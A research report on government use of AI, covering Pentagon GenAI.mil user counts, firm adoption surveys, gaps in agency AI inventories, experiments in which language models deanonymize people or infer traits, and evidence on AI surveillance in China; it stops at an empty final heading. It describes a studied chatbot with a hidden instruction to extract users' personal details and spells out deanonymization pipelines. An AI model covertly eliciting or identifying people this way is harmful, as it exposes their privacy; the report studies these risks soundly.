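GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's military and civilian staff and its contractors can use commercial AI models, mainly for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. It is probably the largest government AI deployment with public user figures, but those figures are hard to reconcile.

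In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million" people, which is the Pentagon's entire workforce. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the number of users at 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gave the same number as daily users. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

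Between 17% and 100% of the workforce uses the platform, depending on which of these numbers one picks. Two of them also conflict, since 2 million people cannot have used it in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, because the Pentagon had already given it at the end of August (Fortune, 2026). The officials may also have counted accounts differently.

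The starting point is also uncertain. Both officials compared the latest total with an earlier count of 80,000 AI users, but Michael dated that count to December 2025 and Mazol to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year before.

The half million regular users seem the most informative number, because many of the others may have tried the platform once and stopped. But the number doesn't show what people use the platform for, since a clerk who drafts a job description and an investigator who asks for a summary of someone's social media posts each count as one user. Mazol also said the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where outsiders will probably learn even less about their use.

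### Why surveys of companies disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports a share of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

The Federal Reserve (2026) notes a break in the series in November 2025, when the survey stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function. A bakery whose bookkeeper uses a chatbot might have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one, so part of any rise across that date comes from the wording. There was real growth before the change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the rate rose by 68% in the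 year to September 2025.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the rate also depends on whether one counts firms or the people who work for them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weighted each firm by its number of employees. For example, suppose 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 90 workers each. If 13 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, that is 18% of firms, but they employ 130 + 450 = 580 of the 1,800 workers, or 32%.

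Surveys of workers give a higher number than the weighted figure, even though the weighted figure counts every employee of a firm that uses AI, including those who never use it themselves. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The surveys cover somewhat different groups of people, but if both are roughly right, many people must be using AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't. Some managers probably don't know what their staff do. The same could be true in government, so an inventory that managers fill in may miss officials who use chatbots on their own initiative.

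The Stanford AI Index 2026, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, gives a much higher rate for organisations, 88%. The figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of respondents in many countries, often at large companies. An organisation counts as a user if it regularly uses AI in at least one part of its business, so one team in a company of 20,000 people is enough.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate |
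|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same survey, with firms weighted by employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Worker survey in Allen | Individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| McKinsey survey in the Stanford AI Index | Staff and managers at organisations worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |

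The firm-weighted Census figure seems the best starting point for judging a claim that "most companies use AI", because it comes from a representative sample and includes small businesses. The worker survey is better for judging how many people's work involves AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has a series fairly close to the Census Bureau's, though it leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. In that series, 13.5% of firms used AI in 2024 and 20% did in 2025.

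### What developers can see in their logs

Developers can measure AI use from the messages people send, without having to ask them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and universities, counted about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. The team used language models to sort a sample of about a million conversations by topic so that no researcher had to read them. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

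Logs are the best evidence of how often people use a model and for what. But the study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, where an agency's official use would appear. Developers also have no logs from open-weight models that a government runs itself, and perhaps none from classified networks. OpenAI chooses what to publish, and nobody outside the company can check the results. A developer could publish the number of government accounts and requests without revealing what anyone asked, which would fill much of the gap that the inventory leaves.

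### One agency, two sources

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, shows how an AI inventory can omit AI covered by an agency's contracts. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found that SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates from a 2020 executive order. The inventory had seven entries, all at an early stage and none with end users yet. A separate summary on SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) page estimates the number of licences for everyday tools.

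GAO also found uses that SBA had never published. In 2021 SBA adopted a machine-learning system to detect fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. It left the system out of its public reporting because the officials responsible for that reporting had asked only the technology office about AI. In 2024 SBA drew up an internal list of 21 uses but did not publish it. Officials could not explain why, because the staff who had worked on the list had left.

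Contract records show that in January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, for a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found the pilot missing from the inventory of AI uses and considered it high-impact. SBA's managers disagreed, even though the software might mark people's loans as fraudulent. They may have reasoned that an official would decide what to do about each loan.

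SBA has a partial excuse, because the inventory covers 2025 and the agency signed the contract in January 2026. But OMB had told agencies to update their inventories in early 2026 where high-impact uses required it. Whether SBA broke the rules may therefore depend on the same disputed "high-impact" label. SBA has since accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect information on AI uses from the whole agency.

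The contract records might not have helped an outsider either. The deal appears in them as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which doesn't mention AI, so a keyword search could easily have missed it. Ranking contracts by size would not have revealed it, since $300,000 is about 0.0003% of the potential value that Brookings counted.

Yet the software may affect many people. In July SBA (2026) announced that it was expanding the work with Palantir to help investigate pandemic programmes that paid out more than $1.2 trillion. By then it had suspended over 150,000 borrowers in five states, which bars them from further SBA loans, and had referred more than 560,000 to the Treasury for debt collection. SBA does not say how many of them Palantir's software had identified, and it may have found most of them by other means. It also has a good reason to look for fraud, which it believes accounted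 for as much as a fifth of the aid. But a reader of its seven entries would have wrongly concluded that SBA does not use AI to examine large numbers of people.

### Which entries to inspect

Even a complete count of AI uses is a poor measure of surveillance, because one entry may be a program that translates leaflets and another may search a database of millions of people. NASA has 425 entries and the FBI has 50, but the FBI's include facial recognition. OMB's form also has no questions about how many people's records a system can search, how often staff search them or what a search used to cost, which a reader would need to know to judge whether surveillance has expanded.

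The form does contain enough to narrow the list. Each agency covered by the rules posts its inventory as a spreadsheet, and a reader should pull out:

- Entries that involve personal information and produce something about a particular person, such as a match, a risk score, a warning or a summary of a file.
- Entries from a vendor that supplies data as well as software, even if the agency answered "no" on personal information. The question covers only information that the agency itself maintains, so an official could answer "no" for a tool that searches a data broker's records.
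- Entries that the agency first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, or that lost the label after 2024. Immigration and Customs Enforcement took uses out of the high-impact group when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses whose output was not the sole basis.
- High-impact entries with no link to a privacy assessment, or with blanks under testing, monitoring and appeals.
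- Pilots that use real people's records. The questions about risk apply only to fully deployed uses, so an agency can run a pilot on a large database without answering them.

Searching the contract records for each vendor's name, without any AI keyword, can then turn up work that has no inventory entry. Comparing inventories from two different years takes care, because agencies rename their uses and some don't give them a permanent number. The vendor and the description of the problem are usually more useful for matching entries than the title.

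For each inventory entry that remains after filtering, the agency should be able to say how many people the data covers, how many searches its staff run in a month, and how they did the job before. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have no inventory to filter, so an outsider has to start with the vendors named in whatever contracts are public.

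## Testing whether a language model adds to what a state can learn about people

Measuring what a language model adds to what an agency can learn about people requires comparing it with the software the agency would otherwise use, on the same data and the same task. The number of people the data covers and how often staff search it don't show the model's contribution, which differs between stages of the work. An agency first collects personal data and joins separate datasets. It may then work out whom an anonymous record belongs to, infer traits that nobody recorded, and search for everyone who fits a description.

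| Stage | Earlier software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies, buys or intercepts records | Makes it worth keeping text that nobody had time to read |
| Joining datasets | Matches shared identifiers, such as phone numbers | Can also match descriptions that share no identifier |
| Identification | Compares structured data, such as places and times | Picks up clues in ordinary writing and looks them up |
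| Inferring traits | Needs a classifier trained for each trait | Needs only an instruction |
| Open-ended search | Finds keywords, or values in a field | Accepts questions about what people believe or might do |

### Collection and joining

Governments collected personal data on an enormous scale before they had language models. Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. These purchases did not depend on a language model. Language models affect collection mostly indirectly, because an agency has more reason to keep transcripts, reports and posts if it has the means to analyse them.

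Earlier software usually joined two datasets by looking for an identifier that both contained. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link records across government and commercial databases. Software could also join records without a shared name or number if they overlapped enough. In an attack published in 2008, two researchers matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film website IMDb.

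In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools. They drew 1,000 Netflix users at random, took a few of one user's ratings, blurred the scores and dates, and asked the agent which of the 1,000 the ratings came from. With eight ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the 2008 method. With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method. But Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right only 53.3% of the time with two ratings, so the advantage depended on the model as well as the amount of data.

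A language model is even less necessary for identifying people in location records. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, though the minimum they could prove was 22%. A police force that knows a few places and times for a suspect could probably find the suspect's phone in a bought dataset with ordinary software. At this stage, a language model adds most when the records are sparse or consist of text.

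### Identification

An anonymous forum post about a bad week at work has no phone number or list of ratings to match. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify the writer anyway. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web search then tried to name the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

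That experiment had no older method to compare with. In a second one, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A model summarised every account. The team then turned the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and picked the 100 nearest accounts for each person. A second model chose the most likely of the 100, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score. When the team accepted only answers with scores high enough for 99% of them to be right, this procedure found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%.

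The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because the Netflix method was designed for ratings and had to work here from a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities, companies and programming languages. But picking the nearest account by meaning alone found only 4.4%. Most of the gain came from reading two profiles side by side and judging whether they fit, much as an investigator would.

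People who reveal less are harder to find. The team also split each Reddit user's posts about films into two accounts and tried to match them. With the threshold set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the team found 48.1% of users whose two accounts had at least ten films in common, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common.

Three studies used a set of 1,250 real, partly redacted interviews about people's use of AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and which included 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 scientists who seemed to discuss a published work, and an agent found the work for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and counted nine correct identifications and two wrong ones. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched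 all 1,250 interviews and matched 43, or 3.4%.

The rate falls from 25% to 3.4% largely because the first study focused on people whose work was easy to look up. None of the three figures is certain, since the researchers had no list of participants and judged the matches themselves. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that it had redacted the transcripts as a courtesy rather than as a safeguard.

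Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that they could check the models' answers. The best models correctly identified the person in about 48% of them. An agency could use the models' own confidence ratings to decide which answers to trust, since between 89% and 97% of the answers that the six strongest setups rated as high-confidence were right. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using only their training. Running a model on a classified network with no outside connection would therefore not prevent this kind of identification.

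Masking names, places and organisations with standard software gave limited protection. In a sample of interviews where at least one model had already identified the person, at least one model could still do so for 85% of the interviews after masking. Wen and Li warn against treating their rates as estimates for a whole population, because all the people behind the interviews had described themselves publicly on Reddit.

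### Inferring traits

An agency can already put a name to most of its files, but it may want to know something about the person that nobody recorded. Staab, Vero and colleagues began the current line of research on inferring such information with language models in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They collected comments by 520 Reddit users and worked out by hand as much as they could about eight traits, including age, income, birthplace and location. OpenAI's GPT-4 then read the comments, and its first guess agreed with the researchers 85.5% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The model cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and was 240 times faster.

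The researchers scored the model only on the 1,066 answers they were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 needed to cover all eight traits for all 520 users. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could recover what a careful reader would find, but it does not measure how often the model would guess wrongly about someone who had revealed nothing.

A model can also get people to reveal more. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out the user's age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59% of the time. Other chatbots played the users, however, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

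Political views are a harder test, because people often discuss other things. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote on subjects such as religion, health and music. The sample had 3,511 Debate.org users, who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users, whom the researchers labelled by their popularity in a partisan forum. The researchers measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of people the model puts in a group who belong there with the share of the group's members it finds. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1 on either site.

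Conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples did nearly as well as GPT-4o when each had to judge a single text. The best scored 0.612 against GPT-4o's 0.647 on Debate.org, and 0.579 against 0.624 on Reddit. A language model's larger advantage may be that it needs no training for the task. An agency that wanted to sort people by their views on a new law would once have needed many labelled examples, but now it only has to write a one-sentence instruction. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but the test was easier than real life because everyone in it supported one of two parties.

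### Open-ended search

All these experiments start with a person or a record and try to learn something about it. An analyst can also start with a description and look for people who fit it. Earlier software could do this using keywords or information already entered in a field, such as finding everyone who phoned a given number. With a language model, an analyst can also ask about things that no field records. Just Security gives the examples of asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to take part in a protest against immigration enforcement.

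A language model probably makes the most difference here, but the evidence is also thinnest because none of the experiments tested this use. The question may have no correct answer. A researcher can check whether a model found the right LinkedIn page, but "unAmerican" means whatever the analyst or the model takes it to mean. The model can still return a list, but nobody can calculate an error rate until someone defines who counts as "unAmerican". For a narrower question, such as who helped to organise a particular rally, an agency could test the model on an old case where the agency already knows the answer, and compare the results with a keyword search of the same files.

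### From the laboratory to a national dataset

The best evidence from real data on a national scale comes from Google searches. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competitors after anonymising it, and Alphabet funded an outside team to test the anonymisation. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team profiled 98,501 named people in six countries from public sources such as conference programmes, then used a model to look for searches each person might have made. The team sent 1,972 suspected matches to Google, which could check them against account names. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle 761.

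The team had therefore identified 0.094% of the people it was looking for. Counting every unsettled match as correct would raise this only to 0.867%. The low figure is more credible because Alphabet, which has to give the data to its rivals, probably had some reason to prefer a high one.

The identification rate was much higher with search records that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They covered about 650,000 users, listed by code number. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of these search histories, and it named ten people whose identities they could confirm from public evidence. Two differences probably explain most of the gap between this 25% rate and the 0.094% for the Google data. The researchers had chosen AOL histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, which made them unusually revealing. Each history also held more than 200 searches by one person,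 while Alphabet had cut the Google data into fragments of at most three searches, with no code to link them.

Much of the data a state holds is more like AOL's than Google's, or already has names on it. Everything in a tax file or a phone's location history is about one person. The 0.094% is mainly evidence that careful anonymisation still gives a lot of protection. An agency with its own records should expect to identify a larger share of people, but not the 67% that Lermen and colleagues reached, because most people write less in public than a Hacker News user who links to a CV.

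The size of the pool also matters, because a larger pool contains more people who resemble each other. With 90% of its answers right, the method that Lermen and colleagues used to match LinkedIn profiles found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of 89,000. Extending the trend, they projected about 45% for a pool of one million and 27% for 100 million.

Such projections are risky. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) compared 476 accuracy curves and found that extending them with simple formulas, including the kind behind these projections, gave large errors. Under the paper's model, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only 21% of the time among 10,000. The paper forecast that face recognition would remain fairly accurate across the world's population,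 but that recognising authors by their writing would get much worse beyond 100 to 1,000 people. The newer method relies more on what people say than on their style and has already remained effective among 89,000 people, so it seems to scale better than recognising authors by style but less well than face recognition.

### What a million files would cost

Suppose an agency wants to assess each of the million files it holds. If an analyst needs an hour per file, the job takes a million hours, or 500 analysts working 2,000 hours each. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed for federal agents, it costs $50 million.

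Now suppose that each file comes to 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. A million files make 50 billion tokens. Developers usually charge per million tokens, so:

cost = 50,000 × price per million tokens

The job costs $50,000 at $1 per million tokens and $500,000 at $10. These prices are illustrative, because rates vary widely between models and the written assessments would cost extra. At these prices, the cost falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Staab and colleagues measured a hundredfold saving, which is at the low end of that range.

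The bill also depends on how much work the model does for each person. If the agency had an agent search the web for each person, as in the identification experiments, each attempt would cost $1 to $4 and the total would be $1 million to $4 million. On the other hand, d'Entremont and colleagues used only about 6,000 tokens per person, because they first narrowed the records with ordinary database searches.

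Either way, the saving is well above the tenfold threshold Bankston and Soltani proposed for constitutional protection. Their 2014 estimates covered the cost of following people, not of reading about them, but expense limits both. A project that needs 500 analysts for a year requires a budget and senior approval, which a $50,000 project may not.

The comparison assumes that the model's assessments are as good as an analyst's and that nobody checks them. Having people check them would add back some of the cost.

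### False alarms

Suppose that 100 of the million people are real targets, such as members of a smuggling ring. The search detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

targets flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent people flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The list has 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred is a target, because targets are rare in the population. The assumed error rate is also optimistic. A search that wrongly flagged one innocent person in five, roughly GPT-4o's error rate in judging Reddit users' politics, would flag about 200,000 people.

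Human review can remove many of these people from the list. Reading 10,098 files at an hour each costs about $505,000. The model's bill brings the total to between $555,000 and $1 million, still 50 to 90 times cheaper than having analysts read everything. The reviewers' accuracy is less certain. If they cleared 95% of the innocent people and kept 95% of the targets, about 500 innocent people and 94 targets would remain on the list.

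Human review seems to have helped only modestly in the Google test. Among the matches that Google could settle, 11.3% were correct when a person had reviewed the model's suggestions, compared with 5.2% when nobody had. The team did not assign cases to review at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Reviewers saw the same fragments as the model and could not check who had typed them. An analyst who rereads the file that misled the model is in much the same position.

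Fresh evidence would clear more of the innocent people. Suppose the agency checks the 10,098 people against a second source, such as travel records, with the same error rates. If the two searches make unrelated mistakes, about 100 innocent people and 98 targets remain flagged. But reviewers may not look for fresh evidence. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to presume that a system's output is correct, and adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. Even good review intrudes on privacy, since officials have to read the files of 9,999 innocent people to clear them.

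An agency can also make the search stricter and accept that it will miss more targets. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of the search's answers that are right:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match to find, and T is how often the search finds it. M is how often the search returns the wrong match for someone who has one, and F is how often it returns a match for someone who has none. When π is small, precision depends heavily on F. They calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, as in the smuggling example, their method could find 9% of those people, and 90% of the matches it returned would be correct.

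For that to hold, F could be no more than about one in a million. The test included only about 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure such a low rate. The 9% presumably comes from a confidence level at which none of the 5,000 produced a false match. That is encouraging, but the true rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

### Whether better analysis could narrow surveillance

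A supporter of these tools could argue that a better model would expose fewer innocent people to scrutiny. In the false-alarm example, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% would shrink the list from 10,098 names to about 1,100, so officials would read the files of about 9,000 fewer innocent people. Similarly, detectives with a witness's description might otherwise read the messages of 500 people who were near a crime, while a model could search them all and show the detectives only the messages of the three people who fit the description. The argument is serious, particularly when the police already hold the data and would otherwise search it crudely, for instance by nationality or neighbourhood.

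The argument assumes that a person has not really been under surveillance if only a model has read their file. That is plausible if the system discards what it reads. But if it stores a summary or a score for each of the 500 people, the police have learned something about all of them, and another officer can look it up later. Technical restrictions on searches and storage could make it more likely that the system discards what it reads.

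It also assumes that the agency searches no more often than before, which is doubtful now that searches cost less. An agency that used to run one search a year, with a list of 10,098 names, might now run one a month, each with a list of 1,100. Its staff would then have about 13,200 names to check each year, although some people would appear more than once.

An agency could answer the question for itself by comparing three yearly counts from before and after it adopts the model: how many people's files it searches, how many of those files officials open, and how many people it then investigates or penalises. If officials open fewer files and the agency does not search more, the model has probably narrowed surveillance. A shorter list of results from each search is much weaker evidence of that.

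## What happened where governments adopted AI surveillance

Agencies seldom publish counts from before and after they adopt a tool, so most evidence of its effects comes from researchers who match purchases to later events, from police statistics, and from documents that reporters and courts have obtained. Strong evidence shows that AI surveillance has spread to many kinds of government. There is good evidence that it helps its operators find wanted people, fair evidence that it reduces protest in Chinese cities, and little evidence that it works for most other uses. There is moderate evidence that it weakens political freedom in autocracies, but the evidence for this in democracies comes mostly from individual cases.

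### Where governments have the tools

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, released the AI Global Surveillance Index in 2019. The index covers facial recognition, "smart city" networks of cameras and sensors, data-driven policing, and automated monitoring of social media. It found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, also by Feldstein, reports that a 2022 update found it in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies.

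The index records which countries have adopted AI surveillance but, as the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* explains, does not separate legitimate uses from unlawful ones. A country with a few smart traffic cameras counts the same as one that tracks an ethnic minority. The index relies on public sources, so it misses secret systems, and the true number of countries is probably higher. In 2019 Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so part of the rise from 75 to 97 countries may come from better searching.

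African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on smart-city surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria.

Buying a surveillance system does not guarantee that it works. Feldstein reports that Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and that crime in the surrounding province then stayed flat or rose for several years. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

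### Protest and facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made the most careful attempt to find out whether AI surveillance helps a government keep control, in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

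They then asked whether unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, led its police to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter:

AI contracts next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as size, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases later rose by about 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter and signed 1.7 contracts, so most purchases must have had other causes.

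A booming city might have had both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably does not affect police budgets directly. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather helped to cause was also followed by more purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, which is probably the safer figure.

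It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest. Police buy more facial recognition where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police already owned more AI:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + prefecture and quarter effects

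They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. When they used a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

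Although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI a police force owns is not, and forces that bought more may also have recruited informers or arrested organisers. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result, and AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect on protest. The second check is limited evidence because the estimate for police AI is imprecise and the two margins of error overlap. News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

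Beraja and colleagues also studied the suppliers, counting the software that each company registered with the government before and after its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years, the companies had produced about ten more products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. The gain included products for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because a police contract brings not only money but also data, such as street-camera footage, that a company can use to train its software. The split between government and commercial products is rough, since the model that sorted them by customer had a median accuracy of 72%.

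Together, the paper's two halves suggest a cycle in which unrest leads governments to buy surveillance AI, the purchases improve the technology, and the better technology helps prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

### What later studies of China found

No one appears to have repeated the weather test, but a study presented in August 2026 comes close, using different data. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone was not reliably associated with a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about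 200 metres and may have pushed some of it 200 to 400 metres away. The city-level result is a correlation, but it matches the earlier finding that cameras matter mainly when software can identify the people they film.

Other researchers give more of the credit to people. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each monitor a block of households and try to settle disputes before they spread. Guo (2024) found in *Under Watchful Eyes* that having more of these workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 procurement contracts. Zhang found that protests fell in cities that used GPS tracking and automated reports to check whether grid workers were on patrol. Surveillance technology may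 therefore reduce protests partly by monitoring the government's own staff.

The effect on ordinary behaviour may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compared national surveys taken around the time of two pilot projects. New surveillance made people more compliant at first, but they became less so as they got used to it, and adding more surveillance did not bring the effect back.

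There is some direct evidence against reading fewer protests as a sign of fewer grievances. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) compared Chinese counties before and after they gained digital surveillance systems, and found that arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose while the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it cannot tell who opposes it, but once it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

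### Which governments buy from abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 deals with 57. The main finding is that, compared with China's exports of other advanced technology, its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern.

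Mature democracies still averaged more surveillance AI import deals per country than autocracies and weak democracies did, at 18.2 compared with 8.5. Mature democracies are richer and buy more of most technologies, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other goods. The data on deals come largely from company announcements and may miss sales that suppliers prefer not to disclose.

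Unrest may have motivated some governments to import surveillance AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. There was no such pattern in mature democracies or in imports from the United States.

Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think a government tightening its control may buy surveillance and weaken elections at the same time, so they do not treat the decline as an effect of the technology. Imports of American AI during unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, though a less certain one, which also suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the product. Of the 21 regimes with above-median imports during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy,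 compared with five of the 23 others. If imports made no difference, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) comes closer to isolating cause and effect. Carter and Carter studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without a project, using data from countries that had not received one. In autocracies, the projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and the targeting of people for what they wrote online. They found none of these effects in democracies, and attribute their absence to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society.

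Huawei's projects include ordinary telephone and internet networks, so Carter and Carter's study is only partly about AI. They also found that regime type did not explain which countries received the projects, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that it did for surveillance AI. Both findings can be true, because nearly every government wants cheap telecommunications and fewer urgently need facial recognition.

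An average of zero across democracies can also include exceptions. *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*, from the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, reports that Indian police scanned the crowds at recent youth protests from vans with 360-degree cameras and compared the faces with police databases. Activists have challenged this in court.

### Effects on crime

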